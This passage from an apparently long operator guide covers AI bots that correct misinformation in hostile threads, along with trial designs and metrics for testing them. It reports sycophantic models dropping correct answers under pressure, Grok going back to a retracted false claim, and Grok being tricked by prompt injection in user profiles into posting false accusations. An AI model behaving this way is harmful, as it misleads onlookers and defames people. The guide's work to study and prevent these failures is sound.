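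How a user presents evidence also affects how models respond to it. Ma and colleagues found that four small models corrected themselves 7 to 15 points less often when a user presented a reference note as a personal opinion. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of a lookup result swayed most models nearly as much as the lookup itself. Someone in a thread could therefore mislead an assistant with an invented citation, and the assistant could ignore a user who has a good argument but no citation. The operator can reduce both risks by having the system find and open the source before it decides anything.

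It also helps if an operator repeats the check in a new session with only the neutral question and the evidence, leaving out the insults and the assistant's first answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that LLMs become more confident in an answer because they have already given it, but also give too much weight to advice that contradicts it. In *The Cost of Conversation*, hiding a model's earlier replies from it improved accuracy about as much as having a user point out which ones were wrong.

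*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes a similar separation inside the model. It identifies the words that apply pressure and the words that carry information, then changes how much attention the model gives to each. In the test prompts, a user pushed one answer and a passage supported another. With the software, one small model followed the user 5.5 percent of the time, down from 22.5 percent, and followed the passage 58.2 percent of the time, up from 44.0 percent.

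### Correcting the assistant's own mistake

When an assistant is wrong, it should normally post the correction itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly bot that asked about their day and their favourite food. Drew then made a false health claim, such as saying that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, either Drew itself, a web page or an expert bot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. The table uses seven-point scales.

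| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced belief by similar amounts, but people rated Drew as more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected itself. Several took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. However, they measured credibility only at the end, so it may have fallen in every group, but by less in the self-correction group.

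The conversations were also private, and Drew raised the mistake without being challenged. In a thread, other users will often find the error first, and an admission may then look forced. The experiment covered only one mistake, so it doesn't show how often a bot can apologise before people stop believing it.

A retraction also has to reach the people who saw the error. When Grok wrongly said that photos from Gaza were taken in Yemen in 2016, users flooded the thread with its verdict, DW reported. An apology in another branch of the thread would have reached few of them. The assistant should attach the retraction to its original reply, begin with what was wrong, and leave the old text readable but clearly marked as wrong. If it deletes the reply, screenshots will keep circulating without the correction. It should also answer any widely read post that quotes the error as proof.

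The operator then has to stop the system from repeating the mistake elsewhere. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, reports that Grok corrected its account of another photo on 28 July 2025, then returned to the false version the next day. This would be less likely if the system checked a shared record of retracted answers before every reply.

### Sorting the replies

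Before the assistant answers anybody, the system should sort what they wrote.

| Type of reply | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | "The planning application says 26 GHz, not 3.5" | Open the source, repeat the check, and post the result even if the answer stays the same |
| New claim | "5G kills bees too" | Apply the same test for speaking as for the first claim, and don't answer automatically |
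| Question | "So is the mast safe?" | Answer briefly, or name the evidence that is missing |
| Insult | "Nobody asked you, toaster" | Don't reply |
| Attempt to recruit the bot | "Tell her she's a liar" | Answer any factual question that is still open, and ignore the rest |

One reply can belong in several rows, so the assistant should look for evidence in it first. "You stupid bot, the planning application says 26 GHz" is insulting, but it may also be right. A reply that only repeats the original claim more angrily gives the assistant nothing to check and needs no answer.

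When someone asks "Are you sure?", the assistant can answer by giving its source. The question isn't evidence of a mistake, although models sometimes treat it that way. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), neutral challenges of this kind changed 4 to 11 percent of answers, while false counterclaims changed 15 to 34 percent.

If the answer hasn't changed, the assistant should say so in its first sentence. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that when models do disagree with a user, they tend to do so indirectly and mix in agreement. In an experiment with 300 people, the researchers found that this ambiguity can leave misconceptions uncorrected.

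Some users go beyond asking the bot to take a side and try to manipulate what it posts. In August 2026, users tricked Grok into posting false accusations by planting text in their profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). The system should therefore treat everything in a thread, including names and profiles, as material to examine and never as instructions.

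### An answer that changes

Suppose the assistant has posted the recommended reply in the mast thread, with its figure for 3.5 GHz. A resident links to the planning application and writes that this mast will transmit at 26 GHz, so the bot's number is wrong. The system opens the application, finds that the resident is right, and repeats the calculation:

E = (4.14 × 10⁻¹⁵) × (26 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.00011 electronvolts

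Breaking a 3-electronvolt bond takes about 28,000 times as much energy. The assistant posts this directly beneath its first reply:

> I'm correcting my earlier figure, which was for 3.5 GHz. The planning application linked above lists 26 GHz for this mast, so each photon has about 1/28,000 of the energy needed to break a typical chemical bond, not 1/200,000. That is still far too little to break DNA directly.

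The new evidence changes the number by a factor of about seven but doesn't change the conclusion, so the assistant corrected only the number. A stubborn assistant would have pointed out that 3.5 GHz is a common 5G frequency, which is true but no longer relevant. A sycophantic one might have apologised and conceded that the mast could break DNA after all.

If the man then writes, "Even the bot admits it was wrong, so who's lying now?", the assistant doesn't have to reply, because he has given no evidence and asked nothing about the mast.

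### When to stop and when to call a person

A reasonable limit is one correction and two follow-ups in the whole thread. The results from *SPINE* give a rough idea of how much a limit could help. GPT-5.6 Terra stated the correct fact on 98 questions and still held to it on 75 after four challenges. If the risk of giving way was the same each time, it gave way to about 6.5 percent of challenges. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 94 questions to 49, or about 15 percent per challenge. On the same assumption, stopping after two challenges instead of four would cut the total risk of giving way from 23 to 13 percent for GPT and from 48 to 28 percent for Gemini.

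None of these experiments tested a limit on follow-ups, so the exact number is a judgement. An operator could allow more if the system checks each reply in a new session, because the pressure then has less chance to build up. New evidence and retractions shouldn't count towards the limit, or the rule would make the assistant stubborn.

In its last follow-up, the bot should say what would reopen the question. In the mast thread it could end with, "I'll reply again if someone posts exposure measurements or another new source." Some users will claim the bot ran away, but another round of the same argument would probably help onlookers less than silence.

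Some replies need a person before the limit is reached. The system should hand the thread over when:

- somebody offers evidence that it can't open or judge, such as a photo of a meter reading
- reliable sources conflict on a point that decides the answer
- the dispute turns into an accusation against a named person
- somebody may be in danger
- the assistant has already reversed itself once and is about to do so again

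The person taking over needs the disputed claim, the sources, every version of the assistant's answer and the reply that caused the handover. They should post under their own role, so that users know a human made the decision. If nobody is on duty, the assistant shouldn't promise that a human will answer. It can say that the point is unresolved and name the evidence that would settle it.

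## Testing whether an intervention works

The assistant in the mast thread has posted its correction, fixed its figure and answered two follow-ups, but its operator still can't tell whether any of this helped. The mother may have stopped replying because she accepted the evidence, or because she was tired of being called an idiot. To find out whether intervening helped, the operator has to decide in advance what would count as success for each audience, then compare threads where the assistant posted with similar threads where it didn't.

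### What to measure

| Outcome | Whom it concerns | Measure | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief accuracy (how closely beliefs match the best evidence) | Onlookers | Ratings of the disputed claim from people who saw the correction and people who didn't | People answering a survey read more carefully than people scrolling |
| Trust in true claims | Onlookers | Ratings of true posts that appear beside the false one | Showing that nothing changed takes a large sample |
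| Later behaviour | The poster | Misleading posts, reposts and replies over the next four weeks | Accounts that close or go private drop out of the data |
| Hostility | Everyone in the thread | Share of replies that contain a personal attack | Labelling software makes systematic mistakes |
| Departure | Everyone in the thread | People who stop replying, or stop posting in the community | Some people leave satisfied |
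| Perceived fairness | The poster and the opponents | Whether each side thinks the correction held both to the same standard | Few angry people fill in questionnaires |

The operator should report belief in true and false claims separately. Wack and Warren describe research that distinguishes between how well people tell true claims from false ones and how inclined they are to believe or doubt claims in general. Suppose readers rate the believability of true posts at 5 out of 7 and false posts at 3, and after a month of corrections those ratings fall to 4.5 and 2.5. Readers believe false posts less, but the gap is still two points, so they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling true posts from false ones.

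Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested whether teaching people about persuasion tricks common in misinformation also changed their belief in true claims. An operator could copy their method. They taught some of their 749 American participants about the tricks, and decided before the experiment to treat a change of up to 0.3 standard deviations as negligible. Belief in true claims averaged 5.08 or 5.09 out of 7 in all five groups, and the data ruled out any change beyond that limit. This is stronger evidence than "no significant difference", which can result simply from a small sample.

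When measuring the poster's later behaviour, the operator should count reposts and replies as well as original posts, because the harm from the Snopes corrections on Twitter appeared only in retweets.

Hostility is hard to measure. Most earlier studies used Google's Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026, and many researchers will turn to LLMs. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared LLM labels with human ones on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12 percent of the harmless comments that didn't contain the word "you", but 51 percent of those that used it or a similar word at least four times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6 and 10 percent. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity rose as threads went on according to Haiku's labels, but fell slightly according to the human ones.

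This could easily spoil a test of a bot, because people argue with a bot by addressing it. Suppose a quarter of replies are attacks whether or not the bot posts, and the software catches all of them. If it also flags 12 percent of harmless replies in ordinary threads and 20 percent in threads with the bot, it will report attack rates of 34 and 40 percent. That false rise of six points would outweigh a real fall of five points.

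High overall agreement with human raters doesn't rule this out, because the errors may still differ between the two sets of threads. The operator should therefore have people label a random sample of replies from both sets, with the bot's own messages removed so that the raters don't know which set they are reading.

A friendly message can also make people less active. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave small awards to randomly chosen Reddit posts and comments and monitored others that got no award. Some awards came from an account that announced itself as a bot. When the bot explained to recipients that they had won a lottery, they posted less over the next 12 hours than people who got nothing. Since even a harmless award can reduce posting, an operator should check what an unwelcome correction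 does.

### Why approval can't replace accuracy

Likes and ratings can be misleading measures of success, although platforms collect them automatically. In a hostile thread, a like on a correction may come from an opponent who enjoys seeing the poster lose. A helpfulness rating is also a form of approval, even when the same raters judge every note, as in Li and Bakker's comparison.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini different instructions and measured how often its answers to factual questions were accurate when a simulated user kept challenging them. It scored 81.9 percent when instructed to put accuracy first, 59.6 percent with no special instructions, and 8.7 percent when instructed to agree with the user.

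They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of these versions, or with a mildly agreeable one, while another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than every other version. Accuracy was measured in a separate test, so the participants weren't necessarily rewarding errors. But an operator who chose between these versions by satisfaction alone would have rejected the most accurate one.

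Many people prefer an AI that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

Clicks are also a weak measure of whether an intervention works. Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, showed advertisements to 28,582 X users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The advertisements encouraged them to follow a reliable source. One version got significantly more clicks than the others, but the advertisements didn't change whom people followed.

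Satisfaction is still worth recording, because people who hate an assistant will stop using it, but it should be reported separately from other results. The same applies to perceived fairness, since people in Parisi and colleagues' study felt more included even though the discussion was no more evenly shared.

### Scoring past cases

The operator can run the easiest useful test before the bot posts anything. The operator collects perhaps 200 real threads on the subjects the bot will cover, with the insults left in. The set should include some true claims and some threads where the bot should not reply. The bot drafts its replies, and people who know the subject score each draft on whether the verdict is right, whether the source supports it and whether the bot should have replied at all.

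Each thread also needs a second version with the political sides swapped. The experts score both versions without knowing which is the original. If the drafts are firmer with one side, the average difference between paired versions will show it, even when both sets of scores are good.

Even if 200 test drafts contain no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. At that rate, a bot that posts 1,000 replies a day would make about 15 serious errors daily.

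Expert time is expensive, so many developers use an LLM as the judge. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) show why an LLM's grades need checking in *From Moderation to Mediation*. They collected 737 hostile Reddit threads and asked 12 models to assess each argument and write a message to calm it. Three LLMs proposed criteria for each thread, another merged the criteria, and three people checked the result. Another LLM then graded the messages.

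The judge, LLaMA-3-8B, is weaker than several of the models it graded. It gave the models average grades from 7.81 to 8.41 out of 10, with one of the smallest models at the bottom and two Claude models at the top. The researchers conclude that the commercial models clearly did better. They may be right, but a spread of 0.6 points could also mean that the judge gives a good grade to almost any polite paragraph.

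The study also compared the AI messages with human ones on features such as length and readability, but not on the judge's grades. The AI messages were much longer and harder to read. An operator can learn more by mixing some human-written replies and some deliberately bad ones into the set the judge grades. If the judge gives the flattering reply to the mast thread a 7.5, its 8.2 for the recommended reply is very weak evidence that the recommended reply is good.

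### Simulating the people in the thread

LLMs can also simulate the poster and the opponents, so an operator can test an intervention on thousands of disputes overnight. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues also inserted messages from six of their models into the threads and generated the simulated users' replies. They report that mediation made these users less toxic but hardly less argumentative. Toxicity scores, based on a list of negative words, ranged from 25 to 40 depending on the mediating model, while argumentativeness scores stayed between 6.0 and 6.4.

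People can keep disagreeing after they stop swearing, and that might be a good outcome. The published results don't include scores for the same threads without a mediator, so readers can't see how far toxicity fell. The paper also names two different models as the one that played the users, which makes the simulation hard to repeat.

A deeper problem is that LLMs don't write like angry people. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine models imitate replies by real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after the researchers tuned the models, software could tell the imitations from the originals 70 to 80 percent of the time, and toxicity was one of the clearest differences. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), opening posts in a simulated forum were about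 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while comments were slightly less toxic than real comments. A bot that replies to comments would therefore be tested in threads unlike those it would meet on a real forum.

Simulations get some patterns right. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), less agreeable simulated users were more toxic, as in real data, and toxic comments drew toxic replies. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), Li, Wertz and colleagues added news to the feeds of simulated Twitter users. For each percentage point of news added, the share of users' engagement that went to news rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points, close to the 1.36 in an experiment with people on YouTube. However, the simulation and the YouTube experiment measured different behaviour, and the researchers recommend using simulation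 to narrow down designs before a human trial.

Simulations can mislead most about the size of an effect. Guo and colleagues gave the same lesson on persuasion to simulated and real Americans. The lesson widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 1.29 points in the simulation, but by only 0.23 points among real people, a change that was not statistically significant. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, an operator who planned a human trial around the simulated result would recruit about one thirtieth of the people needed.

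### Survey experiments with mock threads

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign real people to read different versions of an invented thread. One version of the mast thread could have no correction, another the assistant's reply, and a third a note beneath the post. Readers then rate the disputed claim and a few true ones, and rate them again two weeks later to show whether any effect lasts. Each version needs about 400 readers to give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The sample should include enough people from each side of the dispute for researchers to report each side's results separately.

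*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways of running experiments on social media. Surveys give researchers precise control and are easy to repeat, but they are unrealistic and usually record what people say they would do. A working mock platform, where participants can scroll, like and reply, captures some real behaviour. It also lets some participants miss the correction, as many onlookers would, but participants still know they are in a study.

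### When the question has no right answer

Belief accuracy can't measure an assistant's influence on where the mast should go. For such questions, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a different standard, the deliberative poll. Randomly selected citizens give their opinions, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and then give their opinions again. If an AI moves people's opinions in the same direction as the poll did, the researchers take that as initial evidence that its influence is healthy.

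In one study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six LLMs, three quarters of them about policy and the rest about travel. The policies were 65 proposals from four earlier polls. Proposals that had gained support in those polls also tended to gain support after the policy conversations, and this pattern didn't appear among people who had discussed travel.

The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same. The researchers suggest that LLMs may flatter people more than a human opponent would, but they didn't test this. Participants also rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, although the models' effects on opinion were much the same, which is another reason to treat ratings and effects separately.

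The standard is open to question. Experts choose the briefing material for a deliberative poll, and the researchers accept that nobody can do this without some bias. The four polls date from 2019 to 2023, and opinion on subjects such as AI may have changed since. A manipulative chatbot could also push people in the same direction as a fair discussion, so a match with the polls is little evidence that the AI's method was fair. And an AI would score badly for sharing information that the poll's participants weren't given.

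An operator could use this comparison to look for suspicious influence on national policy questions. It is unlikely to help with a dispute over a local mast, because nobody will have held a deliberative poll about it.

### A field trial with bot replies

Only a trial in real threads can show how people behave when they haven't volunteered to read a correction. *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Askari, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest trials with bot replies. The bots didn't correct anyone, and their language model, GPT-2, is long obsolete, but the trial's design is still useful.

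The researchers randomly assigned 28,457 Twitter users to receive replies from bots with female names and photos, replies from bots with male names and photos, or no replies. For two weeks in early 2023, the 28 bots answered tweets about sport, entertainment and lifestyle. Each reply included a link to a reputable news site and a suggestion to follow its account. No user got more than one reply a day.

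Users who received at least one reply followed about 0.7 more news accounts than the control group. Those who received replies from the female bots also liked slightly more news posts, though this increase appeared only among people who already tweeted about politics. The replies had no clear effect on how much people shared news, posted about politics or liked political posts.

More than a third of the users never tweeted about the chosen subjects during the trial, so the bots had nothing to reply to. Researchers can still compare everyone they assigned to each group, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. This keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the effect, because it includes users who got no reply. Comparing only those who received a reply selects the most active users, so the researchers had to match them with similar people in the control group. The increase in followed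 accounts appeared only in this second, less reliable analysis.

Twitter's data service also failed, leaving complete lists of followed accounts for only 11,254 users. An operator should check that it can collect data on every outcome before posting the first reply. The bots posted 28,211 replies and got 241 answers, so an operator who counted answers would have learned little about what the users who didn't answer thought.

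An operator who can't get a platform's cooperation might consider an open platform such as Bluesky. Condom-Tibau and colleagues say researchers can build their own feeds and labelling services there, and users can choose to join. That makes it easier to get consent than in the covert Reddit experiment, although people who sign up for corrections probably dislike them less than most people do.

### Randomising threads

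A trial of corrections should randomise whole threads, because everyone in a thread can see the bot's reply and react to it. The best time to randomise is after the system has decided to reply and drafted its message. Software then posts or withholds the draft at random, so both groups consist of threads the system had chosen to correct.

If a user tagged the assistant, the control condition could be a private answer, so that everyone who asked still gets help. The trial should exclude threads where a false claim could soon injure someone.

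The same people often post in several threads, so the bot can also affect behaviour in the control threads. Suppose the bot would cut attacks by 5 percentage points, but 40 percent of replies in the control threads come from people who have already encountered it elsewhere, and it has half its usual effect on them there. Attacks in the control threads will fall by 1 point, and the trial will measure an effect of 4 points. An operator can reduce this underestimate by giving all of one poster's threads the same treatment, or by randomising whole communities when their members overlap heavily. It should also record who has encountered the bot before and repeat the analysis using only each person's first thread.

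The operator should preregister the trial by publishing, before it starts, the outcomes it will measure and how it will analyze them. The plan should name possible harms as well as benefits. Oda and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that awards would influence people and planned to adjust for multiple comparisons. After finding mostly null results and a few harmful ones, they reported unadjusted figures. The drop in activity after the bot's lottery award could therefore be a chance result. It would be easier to interpret if they had named it in advance as the main harm to look for.

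### How many threads a trial needs

Suppose 30 percent of replies in control threads contain a personal attack, and the operator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 25 percent. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of independent replies needed in each arm (the threads with the bot or those without it) is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

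The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. But replies in one thread aren't independent, since one insult tends to provoke another. If each thread has 20 replies and the correlation between replies in the same thread is 0.1, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

Each arm would therefore need 3,625 replies, or about 181 threads of 20 replies each. Lengthening the threads to 200 replies would only reduce this to about 131 threads per arm. With 20 replies per thread, detecting a smaller fall, from 30 to 27.5 percent, would require about 745 threads per arm.

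The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the operator should estimate the real figure from old threads. The operator should also count attacks per thread, because a bot that drives calm people away raises the percentage of replies that are attacks. If six of 20 replies are attacks and five calm replies are lost because their writers leave, the share rises from 30 to 40 percent even though the number of attacks is the same.

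### A minimum test plan

A small operator can't run every test. This sequence would catch most serious problems, and each step is a condition for the next:

1. Have experts score about 200 past threads and their swapped twins.
2. Let simulated users attack the bot, and use the results only to find faults.
3. Run a survey experiment that measures belief in both false and true claims, immediately and two weeks later.
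4. With the moderators' permission, run a preregistered trial of at least 181 threads per arm, or whatever number the operator's own data call for.
5. After launch, keep withholding a random tenth of replies as a control group, and have people check a sample of the published ones every week.

The operator should also write down in advance the conditions for switching the bot off. A trial of a few hundred threads will probably miss a harm that happens once in 1,000, so a single incident has to be enough to meet some of these conditions. The limits below are judgements.

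| What happens | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| The bot falsely accuses a named person, or gives advice that could injure someone | Switches it off everywhere until a person has found the cause |
| Accuracy in the weekly sample falls below the confidence required for speaking | Stops replies on that kind of claim |
| Attacks rise by 3 points or more compared with the control threads | Stops public replies and investigates, even if chance could explain the rise |
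| Belief in true claims falls by more than the preregistered limit | Stops until a new version passes the survey experiment |
| The bot treats swapped twins differently | Stops political corrections |
| Moderators withdraw permission | Leaves that community the same day |
| The developer changes the underlying model | Repeats the scored cases before the bot posts again |
| Nobody is available to handle retractions | Pauses new replies |

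Checking the results every week makes false alarms more likely. That is acceptable when checking for harm, because an unnecessary pause means a few missed corrections, but the operator shouldn't declare success on the first good week. The person who can switch the bot off shouldn't have a bonus that depends on how many replies it posts.
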